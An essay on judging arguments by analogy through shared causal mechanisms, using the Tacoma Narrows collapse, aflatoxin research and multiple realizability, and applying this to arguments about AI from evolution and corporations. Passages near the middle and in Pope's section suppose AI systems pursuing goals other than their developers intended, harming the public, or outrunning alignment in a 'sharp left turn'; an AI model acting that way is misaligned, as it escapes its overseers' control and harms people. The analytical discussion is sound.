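# Testing analogies about AI by their causal mechanisms

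## What it means to test an analogy by its causes

To argue from analogy is to infer that two things that are alike in some ways are also alike in another. People often use such arguments to try to predict how artificial intelligence (AI) will behave, based on precedents such as human evolution or the record of business corporations. One way to judge such an argument is to find out what caused the result in the precedent and then look for the same causes in AI. The ideas behind this test come mostly from the philosophy of science and apply to analogies on any subject.

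### The parts of the argument

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) gives the general form of an argument by analogy: S is similar to T in certain known respects, and S has some further feature Q, so T also has Q or something like it. S is the source, the precedent from which the argument starts, and T is the target, the case that people want to learn about. In the arguments that matter here, Q is an outcome that people have seen in the source and predict for the target. A full statement of the argument also lists the known differences between source and target, and allows for features of the source that the target may or may not share.

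In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid argued by analogy for life on other planets. The Earth was the source and the other planets were the target. Reid noted that they all orbit the sun and take their light from it, that they turn on an axis, and that several have moons. The outcome was life, and Reid concluded only that it was "not unreasonable" to expect it elsewhere. Other analogies support much firmer conclusions. Engineers can predict the stresses in a planned structure from the flow of water through a system of pipes, because equations of the same form govern both. So an analogy may show that an idea is worth investigating or that it is probably true, and it helps to know which its author intends. The premises don't guarantee the conclusion in either case.

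Counting similarities is an unreliable way to judge an analogy, because a similarity can weaken the case. Microbes live in frozen lakes in Antarctica, which suggests that simple life might exist on Mars. Mars today is freezing, whereas the Mars of 3.5 billion years ago was probably warmer, so present-day Mars has more in common with the lakes. But cold makes life harder, so ancient Mars was more likely to have had life. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses this example against a more refined theory, which scores analogies by how well their structures match, but it is an equally good objection to counting similarities. Nobody has yet found an acceptable general rule for scoring analogies.

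### Mechanisms, drivers and two kinds of similarity

The count leaves out how each feature affects the outcome. Working that out requires some idea of the mechanism, the chain or arrangement of causes that produces the outcome. The philosophy of science paper *Thinking about mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) describes a mechanism as parts ("entities") and the things they do ("activities"), organized so that they bring about regular changes.

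A causal driver is any factor that helped to produce an outcome. As a simple example, a public address system howls when the microphone picks up sound from the loudspeaker, the amplifier strengthens it, and the loudspeaker plays it back louder, over and over. The drivers of the howl include the amplifier's setting and the distance between the microphone and the loudspeaker.

Suppose somebody predicts a howl in a second hall because there was one in the first. If both halls have the microphone close to the loudspeaker, that is a load-bearing similarity, meaning a shared feature that helped cause the outcome in the source, so the argument depends on it. If both microphones are black, that is an incidental similarity, because a white microphone in the first hall would have howled just as loudly. Whether a feature is incidental depends on the outcome in question. A bridge's colour is incidental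 to whether it falls, but it does affect how hot the steel gets in the sun. Some shared features worked against the outcome in the source, as the cold did in the Antarctic lakes, and these should lower confidence in the prediction.

### The four steps

The philosopher Mary Hesse held that an analogical argument in science is acceptable only if the shared features are causally linked to the outcome. Testing an analogy by its causes means checking for that link.

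1. Describe the outcome exactly. "It went badly" has too many possible causes for anyone to check.
2. List the causal drivers in the source. For each candidate, ask whether the outcome would still have happened without it, or would have been less likely or less severe.
3. Check each driver in the target, and record whether it is present, absent or unknown.
4. Look in the target for causes that would prevent the outcome, and for causes that would produce it by another route.

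The fourth step is easy to forget because it concerns features of the target that have no counterpart in the source. A driver can be present in the target while another mechanism cancels its effect, which philosophers call masking. The driver can also be absent while something else produces the same result.

### The steps applied to a fallen bridge

The first Tacoma Narrows Bridge, a suspension bridge in Washington State, opened on 1 July 1940 and collapsed on 7 November that year. Suppose engineers plan a new suspension bridge at the same spot, and somebody objects that the last one fell down.

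The first step is to say exactly what happened. "It fell down in the wind" is too loose, because the deck moved in two different ways. Even during construction, it rose and fell in long waves. Three engineers, Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff, investigated the collapse for the federal government and published their report, *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge*, in March 1941. They found no evidence that the up-and-down motion had done structural damage, according to the conclusions reprinted in *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940* in the engineering magazine STRUCTURE. On the last morning, the wind reached 42 miles per hour. The deck went from making 38 waves a minute to twisting slowly at 12 cycles a minute, which tilted the roadway 45 degrees each way. About an hour later, most of the main span dropped into the water. The outcome to carry over into the analogy is therefore a twisting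 motion that grows in a moderate wind until the deck breaks.

The second step is to list the drivers, and the board put flexibility first. The deck's stiffening girders were only 8 feet deep on a centre span of 2,800 feet, a ratio of 1 to 350, and the deck was also unusually narrow and light. A rejected design by the state engineer Clark Eldridge, with a stiffening truss 25 feet deep for the same crossing, allows a rough check. According to the Washington State Department of Transportation's *Lessons from the failure of a great machine*, engineers who have studied Eldridge's design think it would still be standing. If they are right, a different deck would have changed the outcome even with the same place, date and weather.

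The shape of the deck mattered as well. Its girders were solid plates that wind could not pass through. In cross-section the deck looked like a low, very wide letter H, with the girders as the uprights and the roadway as the crossbar. *Tacoma Bridge Failure*, by the physicists Green and Unruh, explains the effect through negative damping. Ordinary damping drains energy from a swinging object until it stops. With negative damping, the motion draws in energy and grows, as the sound does in the howling loudspeaker.

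They set out a model by the researcher Larsen in which the energy comes through vortices, swirls of low-pressure air. Each time the twisting deck passes level, a vortex forms at its windward edge, pulls the deck towards itself and drifts across to the other side. Once the vortex has passed the middle, its pull turns the deck the opposite way. Whether it adds or removes energy overall depends on how long the crossing takes. The vortex removes energy in a light wind, when the crossing takes more than one full cycle of twisting, and adds energy in a stronger wind, when the crossing takes less than a cycle.

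The changeover comes when U × P / D is between about 3.6 and 4.0, where U is the wind speed, P the time for one cycle and D the width of the deck. For a deck 39 feet wide that twists once every five seconds, the threshold is roughly 20 miles per hour, half the wind speed of that morning. In Larsen's simulations, perforating the solid sides raised the threshold severalfold, which is good evidence that the shape was a driver.

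Wind is the third driver, but the model doesn't explain why the wind had been above the threshold for hours before the deck began to twist. The board concluded that the twisting probably started when a band tying the deck to the north cable at mid-span slipped. The slipped band belongs on the list too, as the event that triggered an existing weakness.

The date and colour are not among the causes, because the same deck in the same wind would have twisted in 1935 or under another coat of paint. The place matters only because of its wind. Bad workmanship might have mattered, but the board judged the materials and workmanship to be of high quality.

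Experts still disagree about parts of the mechanism. Physics textbooks long taught that the bridge fell through resonance, in which pushes arrive in time with an object's own rhythm, as when somebody pushes a child on a swing. Green and Unruh object that a deck of this kind would have shed regular vortices about once a second at that wind speed, five times too fast to match the bridge's motion. Physics Today's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge collapse* reports that later authors have rejected the resonance explanation. The dispute matters somewhat for a new bridge, because resonance would make particular wind speeds dangerous, while negative damping makes every speed above a threshold dangerous. But STRUCTURE notes that the span's length, shallowness, narrowness and light weight contributed under all the rival theories. People can be fairly sure of the causes before they know exactly how those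 causes worked together.

The third step has a real target, the replacement bridge that opened in October 1950. The figures in the table come from WSDOT's pages and STRUCTURE.

| Feature | 1940 bridge | 1950 bridge | Role in the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Site | Tacoma Narrows | Tacoma Narrows | Incidental, apart from the wind |
| Opening | July 1940 | October 1950 | Incidental |
| Wind | 42 mph on the day | Gusts near 100 mph | Driver |
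| Centre span | 2,800 feet | 2,800 feet | Driver, because length adds flexibility |
| Stiffening | Solid girders, 8 feet deep | Open trusses, 33 feet deep | Driver, through stiffness and shape |
| Width between cables | 39 feet | 60 feet | Driver, through stiffness |

The new bridge is as long as the old one and faces the same wind, but it lacks the flexibility and solid sides that helped bring the old one down. WSDOT's *Aftermath* puts the new structure at 58 times the rigidity of the old one, and air can pass through its trusses. A count of similarities would still make the new bridge look doomed, because it is the same type of bridge, with the same span, on the same piers and in the same wind.

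In the fourth step, we find some protection that the first bridge lacked. The designers put strips of open steel grating in the roadway to let air through and fitted hydraulic shock absorbers at three points to damp motion. In wind-tunnel tests, a model with the gratings barely twisted.

The engineers also had to check for other possible causes of collapse. The new superstructure was 60 percent heavier than the old one and would stand on piers that had been through the collapse and 17 earthquakes, so the engineers examined the piers and found them sound. An engineer who checked only for the causes of the Tacoma collapse would have missed the problem that closed London's Millennium footbridge a day after it opened in 2000. The bridge and the people walking across it were reinforcing each other's movement, which can happen without wind.

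The four steps led to the conclusion that the new bridge would not fail the way the old one did, and so far that has been correct. According to WSDOT's *The bridge machine since 1950*, the replacement has never galloped.

Testing an analogy by its causes depends on knowing those causes, and bridge engineers in the 1930s had misread theirs. Wind had wrecked several light suspension bridges in the nineteenth century, but the leading designers blamed heavy traffic and poor workmanship, so they didn't consider wind as a cause. The federal board added that nobody had realized that forces which had destroyed much shorter and lighter bridges could affect one of this size. The designers had assumed that the difference in scale would protect the bridge, without checking whether it did.

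### Two arguments about AI

The argument from evolution is an analogy between human beings and AI systems. Natural selection favoured traits that raised inclusive genetic fitness, which is an organism's effect on the spread of its genes through its own offspring and those of its relatives, weighted by relatedness. Yet people use contraception and want many things besides descendants. Developers shape AI systems by rewarding some behaviour over other behaviour, so the conclusion is that these systems may also end up pursuing something other than what their developers intended.

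In the argument from corporations, the source of the analogy is the corporation, which governments permit because it is supposed to benefit the public. Some corporations have nonetheless polluted rivers or hidden the dangers of their products when that was profitable. People who make this argument predict that a capable AI system with a narrow goal would harm the public in a similar way.

Both arguments are harder to test than the one about the bridge. Farquharson, the engineering professor who ran the wind-tunnel tests, could build a model at one-fiftieth scale and alter its deck, but nobody can rerun human evolution with one cause removed. People also disagree about the drivers in each source and about what goes on inside AI systems. Even those who accept the four steps can disagree about what the results show. If a driver of the human outcome is present in AI training, something else in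 the training may mask its effect. If the driver is absent, the argument may fail, or the outcome may still come about another way. If nobody can tell whether the driver is present, it is unclear whether the analogy keeps some of its force or has none until somebody finds out.

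## The case for requiring a shared mechanism

On the strictest view, a precedent supports a prediction only if whatever caused the outcome in the source also operates in the target. The piers that the two Tacoma bridges share would then be no reason to expect a second collapse of the same kind. Several philosophers have defended different versions of this requirement.

### Hesse's causal condition

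In her 1966 version, Mary Hesse represented an analogy as a table with one column for the source and one for the target. Each row pairs similar features, such as the Earth's moon and Mars's moons. Causal relations run down each column, from a system's features to the outcome they help produce.

Hesse required that the relations within the source be "causal relations in some acceptable scientific sense" and that there be no compelling reason to deny that the same kind of relation holds in the target. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she added that an analogy fails once the target is shown to lack an essential property or causal relation of the source. For example, physicists once treated heat as a fluid, which helped them work out how heat spreads. Conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow, so when they discovered that heat is not conserved, the analogy was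 no longer acceptable on Hesse's account.

The philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch's *A causal approach to analogy* quotes an example of an argument that there are people on the moon because there are people on the Earth. The argument is strong if the features the two share helped produce human life on Earth, and weak or invalid if the ways in which the moon differs tend to prevent human life.

Hesse's condition may be too strict. In 1749 Benjamin Franklin predicted that pointed metal rods would attract lightning, because they attracted "electrical fluid" in the laboratory. He listed twelve properties shared by lightning and the fluid, including the colour of the light and the noise, but knew of no causal link between any of them and the attraction to points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a persuasive argument that the condition would exclude. A defender of the condition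 could answer that the twelve properties were good evidence that lightning and laboratory electricity were the same thing. In that case, whatever drew electricity to a point in the laboratory would also act in a thunderstorm, and Franklin was relying on a shared mechanism that nobody could yet describe.

### Pietsch's rule about differences

Pietsch starts from the differences between source and target. His rule covers only what he calls predictive analogies, which people use to forecast something or decide what to do, as when they test a drug on mice. James Clerk Maxwell was using a conceptual analogy when he borrowed the mathematics of heat to build a theory of electricity, and the test of a conceptual analogy is whether it proves fruitful. A forecast, by contrast, can turn out false, and Pietsch holds that only a causal connection makes it reliable. The arguments about AI from evolution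 and from corporations are usually forecasts.

In its simplest form, the rule is that the outcome carries over if and only if all the differences between source and target are causally irrelevant to it. But almost anything can matter in some situation. The position of the stars at a person's birth has no effect on most lives, but it might affect someone superstitious enough to act on a frightening horoscope. Pietsch therefore defines irrelevance within a context. Feature A is irrelevant to outcome C in context B if C occurs both with and without A, while nothing else that matters to C changes. For example, a switch is irrelevant to a lamp if the lamp stays lit when someone turns off only that switch.

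Pietsch's final version considers all the differences between source and target together, against the background of everything they have in common. It therefore allows for differences that matter separately but cancel out, and for a target in which another cause of the same outcome replaces the original one. This makes the rule slightly more permissive than requiring the same mechanism. But anyone who relies on a replacement cause has to know that it is present and strong enough, and the prediction then depends mainly on that knowledge and very little on the precedent.

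The rule also applies when nobody can tell whether the target has a particular driver. If that driver is the only unknown and every other difference is irrelevant, the inference is as likely to hold as the driver is to be present. For example, if there is a one in four chance that the target has the driver, the outcome also has a one in four chance. When several drivers are unknown, one adds up the probabilities of the combinations that would make a difference. On this account, ignorance weakens an analogy without destroying it, but the probabilities have to be estimated, usually from knowledge of the target.

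### Norton's facts of analogy

The philosopher of science John Norton, in *The Material Theory of Induction*, doubts that any rule of this sort can be complete. The basic form of an argument from analogy has led scientists to some true conclusions and many false ones. Galileo saw depressions on the moon that looked like seas on Earth, but they contain no water. Sound travels through air and water waves travel through water, so nineteenth-century physicists expected light waves to have a medium too, which they called the ether. Relativity theory later gave physicists little reason to believe it existed. The causal link in the source was real, since sound does need a medium, but physicists were wrong to expect the same of the target, light.

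Philosophers have tried to repair the form of analogical arguments by adding conditions to it. Norton thinks there will always be cases the conditions don't fit. He also objects that Hesse relies on causation, though philosophers have no agreed general account of what it is. In his view, a particular fact about the world that covers both source and target justifies an analogical inference. He calls this the fact of analogy.

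Galileo's discovery of mountains on the moon shows what Norton means. In 1610 Galileo reported bright points in the dark part of the moon, just ahead of the advancing edge of sunlight. The points grew and then merged with the lit area. On Earth, the rising sun likewise lights the mountain tops before the plains. The fact of analogy is that in both places straight rays of sunlight produce the pattern of light and shadow. Once Galileo accepted that, he could use geometry to calculate that the moon's mountains were up to four miles high. Norton points out that the Earth was only a convenient example. Galileo could equally have mentioned somebody turning their head in a room with one lantern, where the light catches the tip of the nose first. The inference worked because sunlight casts shadows on the moon, and the moon's general resemblance to the Earth added no support.

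Engineers already test some analogies by measurement. The Reynolds analogy is that the same process carries both momentum and heat out of a fluid flowing through a tube. If that is right, then f/8 = St, where f measures friction and St, the Stanton number, measures heat transfer. The equation is useful because friction is much easier to measure than heat transfer. Engineers measured both sides to find out how far they could trust it. It is roughly right for gases in turbulent flow, but fails for liquids in turbulent flow and for any fluid in smooth flow.

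Paul Bartha (2020), in *Norton's material theory of analogy*, agrees with Norton that no universal scheme for analogies exists, but objects that people are often trying to establish the fact of analogy, so they can't use it as a starting point. This objection fits arguments about AI, where people disagree about whether AI training and human evolution share a mechanism. Norton allows inferences from a conjectured fact of analogy, but they are only as safe as the conjecture.

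### Aflatoxin in rats, mice and people

Hesse, Pietsch and Norton all leave a practical problem unsolved. To confirm that the target has the right mechanism, people seem to need the knowledge they hoped to get from the precedent. The philosopher Daniel Steel calls this the extrapolator's circle, where extrapolation means inferring that a causal relation found in one system or population holds in another. In his 2008 book *Across the Boundaries*, he proposes comparative process tracing as a way out.

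*Problems with using mechanisms to solve the problem of extrapolation* (Howick, Glasziou and Aronson, 2013) describes a two-step method for extrapolating from a source to a target. Researchers first work out the mechanism in the source, stage by stage. Then they compare the source and target only at the stages where they are likely to differ in ways that affect the outcome. This requires some knowledge of the target, but much less than its whole mechanism.

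Steel's main example is aflatoxin, a poison from moulds that grow on stored food. It causes cancer in rats, but experiments did not find the same effect in mice. People with more exposure to aflatoxin have a higher risk of cancer, but that correlation might have had another explanation, and nobody could ethically feed aflatoxin to volunteers to find out. General resemblance did not help settle the question, because rats and mice are more like each other than either is like a human being, yet the experiments on them supported opposite conclusions.

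AOP-Wiki, a database of the steps by which chemicals cause harm, describes how aflatoxin can cause liver cancer. The liver converts aflatoxin into a reactive form, which binds to DNA and forms a DNA adduct. If the cell repairs the adduct badly or not at all, a mutation can result, which can eventually lead to cancer.

Metabolism was the obvious place to look for differences between species, because whether a compound causes cancer often depends on how the body processes it. *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, Trott's review of Steel's book, quotes the main comparisons. In phase I of metabolism, enzymes alter the molecule, which for aflatoxin produces the dangerous form. Phase I was similar in all three species but ran faster in mice. Someone who compared only this phase might have expected mice to be the most vulnerable.

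In phase II, the body converts the products of phase I into something less harmful. Mice are extremely good at this, whereas rats and humans are not. Mice therefore have the driver, but phase II removes the poison before it can do much damage.

In the livers of live rats, the reactive product bound to DNA at guanine, one of its four bases. Cells with this damage had unusually many mutations in which an adenine-thymine pair replaced a guanine-cytosine pair. The same mutations appeared in several kinds of cultured cells, including human cells. They also appeared in activated oncogenes, which can drive tumour growth, in rats given aflatoxin but not in the control animals.

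So the rat was the better model for humans. Humans lack the efficient phase II that protects mice, so the mice's good health did not show that people were safe. At the later stages, human cells reacted as rat cells did. The researchers reached this conclusion without following the whole process from exposure to tumour in any person.

The comparison also gave a rough idea of the size of the effect. Human cells had considerably more aflatoxin adducts than rat cells, so Trott suggests treating the effect in rats as a lower bound for the effect in humans. But the human cells were in laboratory dishes and the rat cells were in living rats. As Trott notes, that difference could explain some of the gap, and a comparison with rat cells in dishes would help show how much.

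### Using a later stage to check earlier ones

Researchers often can't observe every stage at which the source and target might differ. Steel's shortcut is to compare a later stage. Suppose a process runs from A through B and C to D, and only D is visible in the target. If any important difference at B or C would also change D, a match at D is evidence that B and C are similar enough. A mismatch at D means something earlier is different, though researchers can't tell what from the mismatch alone.

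DNA adducts can serve as D. The number of adducts in a liver depends on how much aflatoxin reaches it, how fast phase I activates the poison and how much of it phase II removes. A similar number in two species suggests that any differences at those stages have had little effect overall, but it doesn't show whether later stages, such as DNA repair, are similar too.

*Assessing the role of evidence of mechanisms in causal extrapolation* (Pérez-González and Iranzo, 2021) reports two conditions that Steel attached to the shortcut. First, no path to the outcome may bypass the later stage. If aflatoxin could also cause tumours without binding to DNA, a count of adducts would miss that route. Second, the earlier stages must leave a distinctive mark on the later one. An aflatoxin adduct is distinctive because it contains part of the aflatoxin molecule. A fever would be a poor marker for almost any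 disease because so many diseases cause one. Pérez-González and Iranzo think people often know too little about a mechanism to tell whether it meets these conditions.

Steel developed the idea further in 2010 with chain graphs, which can have undirected lines as well as the arrows from cause to effect found in an ordinary causal diagram. Arrows can show what causes what inside the rat and inside the human, and a line can join a stage in one to the matching stage in the other. Learning about either stage is a reason to change one's mind about the other, even though neither causes the other.

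The graphs help explain why distinctive marks, or "fingerprints", are useful. Two different mechanisms can produce the same visible result, so a match between source and target may be spurious. A mark that only one mechanism leaves rules out the alternatives. Climate scientists reason this way when they note that greenhouse gases warm the lower atmosphere and cool the stratosphere, whereas a brighter sun would warm both.

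Chain graphs also satisfy the Markov condition. Roughly, once people know the state of everything between two points in the graph, learning about one point gives them no further information about the other. This makes the extrapolator's circle more precise, because a study of the source can add something only while the connecting parts of the target are at least partly unknown. Distinctive marks make it possible to learn from the source before those parts are fully known.

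### Why one difference can outweigh many similarities

Pérez-González and Iranzo distinguish two roles for evidence about mechanisms. Similarities between the mechanisms support an extrapolation, and more similarities support it better (the positive role), but a single relevant difference is enough to leave it unjustified (the negative role). A difference is relevant if it could affect whether the causal relation holds in the target.

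The asymmetry exists mainly because it takes less knowledge to show that two mechanisms differ than to show that they are alike. Researchers can discover that mice and humans differ in phase II while knowing little about the rest of the process. To show that the mechanisms are alike, they would have to compare all or most of the stages at which the two might differ, and they seldom know all those stages.

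Howick and colleagues give the example of a programme in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu that provided extra food, health care and advice to mothers and young children. Severe malnutrition among children aged 6 to 24 months fell by at least a third. Bangladesh set up a similar project, but independent reviewers found little sign that it had any effect. The children's biology was presumably much the same in both places, but families in Bangladesh often gave the extra food to other members of the household. The project also directed its advice at mothers, although men did the shopping and, in many homes, the mother-in-law was in charge. Anyone who knew even one of these facts beforehand would have had good reason not to count on the same result in Bangladesh.

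Masking further weakens similarity as evidence. Pérez-González and Iranzo describe a military unit in which everybody eats regulated meals. When the soldiers exercise more, they burn more calories and lose weight. Suppose a doctor recommends exercise to people with painful knees to help them lose weight. Exercise burns calories for them too, so the mechanism is present. But exercise also increases appetite, and nobody controls what these people eat. They may eat enough to lose very little weight, or even to gain some. A researcher who compared only how the two groups burn calories would find a close match and wrongly predict similar weight loss.

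Measuring the overall effect in the target would protect against masking, but people who could do that would hardly need the precedent. Confidence in a mechanism can also be badly misplaced even when the population stays the same. Doctors expected certain drugs to save lives after heart attacks by suppressing extra heartbeats. In a trial, 4.5 percent of patients on two of the drugs died of cardiac arrest or an irregular heartbeat, compared with 1.2 percent of those on a placebo.

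Hidden mechanisms could in principle also upset a negative conclusion, by compensating for the known difference. Pérez-González and Iranzo reply that the compensation would have to be exact, which is very unlikely in a complex system. Their reply is convincing when the prediction is a precise quantity, but less so when it is only about whether something will happen, because rough compensation may then be enough. Predictions about AI are often of the second kind.

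Successful positive cases include aflatoxin and the link between a cholesterol-rich diet and hardening of the arteries, which was extrapolated from rabbits to humans. Such successes are much rarer outside biology. Steel examined several extrapolations in the social sciences and could not find one that worked this way, which should worry anybody who argues about AI from the behaviour of corporations.

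Pérez-González and Iranzo add that blocking an extrapolation only means that the source is no longer a reason to expect the outcome in the target. The outcome may still occur, and other evidence might support the same prediction, including evidence from a different population. For example, the designers of the second Tacoma bridge were right to examine the piers even though they had removed the causes of the first collapse.

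### Pope's conditional

The AI researcher Quintin Pope (2023) applies an especially blunt version of this requirement to AI in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*. The "sharp left turn" is a predicted moment when the abilities of AI systems leap ahead and the methods for keeping them aligned with human aims stop working. People who expect it often point out that human abilities grew explosively in a very short time by evolutionary standards. Pope argues that if we understand the mechanism behind the human leap, and it does not apply to AI development, then there is no reason to mention evolution when forecasting the pace of AI progress, even as an illustration.

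Pope imagines engineers trying to build reliable cars. Somebody warns them that their cars may explode, because cars from an earlier company, EVO-Inc., sometimes did. The engineers investigate and find that insane space clowns run EVO-Inc. and that its cars have armed landmines instead of hubcaps. Pope concludes that other carmakers can learn practically nothing from EVO-Inc. It would be a mistake to infer that cars in general tend to explode.

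Drawing lessons from EVO-Inc. could even make other cars worse. A company that studied EVO-Inc.'s crash records might conclude that drivers need protection from fragments flying at supersonic speed. It might then put armour between the driver and the wheels, which would not stop the fuel tank from catching fire.

The example is persuasive because the engineers have found the landmines. Before they investigated, it would have been careless to ignore the explosions at EVO-Inc. The conditional applies only once people understand the mechanism in the source and know enough about the target to rule it out there. Pope believes both conditions hold for the human leap and AI training, but someone can accept the conditional and dispute either condition.

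Pope goes further than Pérez-González and Iranzo by excluding evolution even as an illustration. Critics object that different mechanisms can produce the same outcome. But Pope agrees with Pérez-González and Iranzo that rejecting an analogy blocks an inference without showing that its conclusion is false. Pope accepts that ordinary cars can catch fire and that AI progress could speed up suddenly for reasons unrelated to evolution, for example if AI systems took over much of the work of AI research. The evidence for that would have to come from AI research itself.

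## The case for counting outcomes that arose from different causes

A quartz watch has no mainspring. A battery powers it, and a vibrating crystal controls its movement. An inspector who had only ever seen mechanical watches, and who looked for the same parts in a quartz watch, might wrongly conclude that it could not tell the time.

Almost everyone in this dispute, even Pope, agrees that an outcome can occur without the mechanism that produced it in the source. They disagree about whether the source is still evidence once people know that the target lacks that mechanism.

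### Pain and money

Philosophers of mind have argued since the 1960s about a similar question, whether different underlying mechanisms can produce the same kind of state or outcome. They call this possibility multiple realizability. Much of the argument goes back to Putnam's *The nature of mental states* (1975), which first appeared in 1967.

Hilary Putnam's opponents held that pain is a particular physical and chemical state of the brain. Putnam pointed out that the same state would then have to occur in every mammal, reptile and octopus that is in pain, and in any extraterrestrial that can suffer, but never in a creature that cannot feel pain. The opponents made the same claim about every other mental state, so one exception would refute them. Putnam thought it overwhelmingly likely that somebody could find one, perhaps by comparing hunger in a mammal and an octopus.

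Putnam proposed that pain is a functional state. On this view, a state is pain because of its causes, its effects and its relations to other states, whatever the creature is made of. Similar behaviour in two creatures is then a reason to suspect similar functional organization, but a much weaker one to suspect similar physical details.

Fodor (1974), in *Special Sciences*, extended the argument to scientific laws such as Gresham's law, which holds roughly that bad money drives out good, because people spend the worse coins and hoard the better ones. People have paid each other with shell beads, dollar bills and signed cheques, and no useful physical description covers all of these. Fodor argued that this affects neither whether the law is true nor how well the evidence confirms it. If so, an economist who has watched people hoard silver may be able to predict what they will do with banknotes.

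The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Multiple Realizability* describes a similar case from the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn. A pedestrian in the United States sees a car accident, rushes to a phone and dials 9, then 1. Anyone watching can predict that the next digit will be another 1. A brain could have learned the emergency number in countless ways, and the observer doesn't need to know which one applies.

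These examples show that people can make good predictions without knowing any of the physical details, but not that a prediction can work without any shared cause. People hoard silver and banknotes for the same reason, and anyone who dials 911 after an accident knows the number and wants help. A defender of the shared-mechanism requirement could accept all these cases and say that they do share a mechanism, described more abstractly.

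### Kim's objection

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim was willing to grant that pain has many physical bases, but thought this made it harder to generalize about pain. In *Multiple Realization and the Metaphysics of Reduction* (1992), he compares pain to jade, which turned out to be two minerals with different molecular structures, jadeite and nephrite. Suppose people have examined millions of pieces of jade and found all of them green. They seem to have excellent evidence that jade is green. If they then discover from their records that every piece was jadeite, they still have excellent evidence about jadeite, but none about nephrite.

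A generalization is projectible if the cases seen so far are a reason to expect the next case to fit. Kim argues that generalizations about a mixed category like jade are not projectible, because otherwise evidence would be far too easy to get. Block (1996) gives an example in *Anti-Reductionism Slaps Back*. Suppose records show that ibuprofen helped all 50,000 people with rheumatoid arthritis who took it. They all also have "arthritis or lupus". If people could project from that combined category, the records would be strong evidence that ibuprofen helps with lupus, even though they contain no information about that disease.

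Evidence about one part of a combined category sometimes applies to the rest. African emeralds are good evidence about non-African emeralds because they are all the same kind of stone. Kim thinks pain is more like jade, which is two different minerals. On his view, if sharp pains at random intervals make humans anxious, that is because of how human brains are wired. Martians with very different wiring might also feel pain, but the human case alone would be no reason to expect the same anxiety in them.

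In an argument from analogy, the source corresponds to jadeite and the target to nephrite. For example, someone might say that humans and AI systems are both products of optimization, a process that keeps whatever scores best by some measure, and infer from the human case that such products tend to develop goals of their own. If humans and AI systems share little besides that description, Kim's objection applies, and the human case is evidence only about humans. The person making the argument has to show that "product of optimization" is a category like emerald, which is close to what Hesse and Pietsch already required.

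Multiple realizability helps critics of that requirement less than it first appears to. It explains how an AI system could reach the human outcome through different causes. But if those causes have nothing in common with the human ones, we can't use one case to learn about the other. The philosopher Colin Klein found this pattern in materials science, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Steel and glass can both be brittle, but few if any discoveries about brittle steel apply to brittle glass.

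### What carries over between unlike systems

Ned Block, another philosopher of mind, thinks Kim is partly right but exaggerates how different the mechanisms are likely to be. Block argues that the laws of nature limit the ways of making a thing that fits a given description. He calls this the Disney Principle, because teacups talk in Walt Disney's films, but anything that talks in the real world needs more structure than a teacup. Similarly, a thinking thing probably can't consist entirely of gas. Selection, learning and design also push different things towards the same result. Pens differ in their materials and in how they work, but they don't dissolve in ink, and someone who has examined a few can safely expect the same of the next one.

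Block concludes that projection is a matter of degree and depends on which feature people want to project. The psychologist Roger Shepard studied how animals and people generalize from one thing to another, as when somebody who liked a new fruit reaches for a similar one. In all the data he looked at, including pigeons' perception of colour and people's perception of Morse code, the probability of generalizing fell roughly exponentially as the two things became less alike. Given a few simple assumptions about a creature's needs and surroundings, a good engineer would build the same curve into it. Block would therefore expect to find the curve in the next evolved creature, and even in an all-purpose artificial intelligence.

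Other features depend on how a particular body works. In the Second World War, some pilots of unpressurized aircraft felt pain from old dental work, done without a local anaesthetic, when their sinuses expanded. This is probably a by-product of how human nerves are wired, and a creature whose pain worked differently would be unlikely to share it without inheriting it from a common ancestor.

Someone who argues from evolution to AI could use the same distinction. If almost any process of selection would produce a given feature of the human outcome, that feature may carry over to AI even though brains and computer chips are very different. If the feature came from some peculiarity of human biology, it probably won't.

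Sorting the features is hard, though, because plausible stories about what selection favours are easy to invent. For example, a person running from a bear on a sprained ankle would do better to ignore the ankle, even if one might expect any evolved creature to find pain distracting because that makes it attend to the injury. Block uses this example to warn that people seldom know which regularities of human mental life natural selection favoured and which are by-products.

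### How common the true cases are

The philosopher Lawrence Shapiro has challenged the assumption that multiple realization is common. Steel and aluminium corkscrews, for example, count as the same way of removing a cork, because the metals do not differ in any respect that matters for the job. Shapiro presents believers in multiple realization with a dilemma. If two mechanisms share most of the features that matter to the outcome, they are really the same mechanism. If they share few, then few laws will be true of both, and those laws will be "numbingly dull", such as his example that every mousetrap can catch mice.

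Shapiro and Thomas Polger later set out a stricter test. According to Polger and Shapiro, in *The Multiple Realization Book*, two types of thing are multiple realizers of a kind if they meet four conditions:

1. One way of classifying things puts them in the same kind.
2. Another way of classifying things puts them in different kinds.
3. The features that separate them are among those that made them count as the same kind.
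4. The difference between them is distinct from the ordinary variation within the kind.

According to Godman's review of *The Multiple Realization Book*, a watch tells the time by releasing and controlling energy. Mechanical and quartz watches pass the test because they do this in different ways. Two watches that differ only in colour fail, and so do two watches that differ only because one runs slow.

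Many popular examples are weaker. In one experiment, researchers rewired ferrets so that signals from their eyes went to the part of the brain that normally processes sound. The ferrets could see, but less well than normal ferrets. Levin (2016), reviewing *The Multiple Realization Book*, adds that their vision was good only to the extent that the cells in the hearing area had rearranged themselves to resemble those in the visual area. This makes the ferrets a weak example of one ability with two physical bases, since they could see partly because their brains had rebuilt some of the usual mechanism.

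Polger and Shapiro conclude that the evidence for widespread multiple realization is much weaker than most philosophers suppose. In *Evidence and Modality*, they argue that their opponents can't simply fall back on the claim that multiple realization is possible, because that should be harder to show if there are no actual cases.

Godman thinks Polger and Shapiro's test is too demanding when it insists that normal and rewired ferrets perform identically, since people differ in working memory and psychologists still study it as one thing. Levin thinks Polger and Shapiro are too ready to treat mechanisms as the same. They suggest that the processing units of a machine with a mind like ours might not differ relevantly from human brains, but if silicon circuits can count as relevantly similar to brain cells, then almost anything can. Polger and Shapiro would split memory into several kinds with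 different physical bases, whereas the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Multiple Realizability* describes it as probably one kind with many physical bases.

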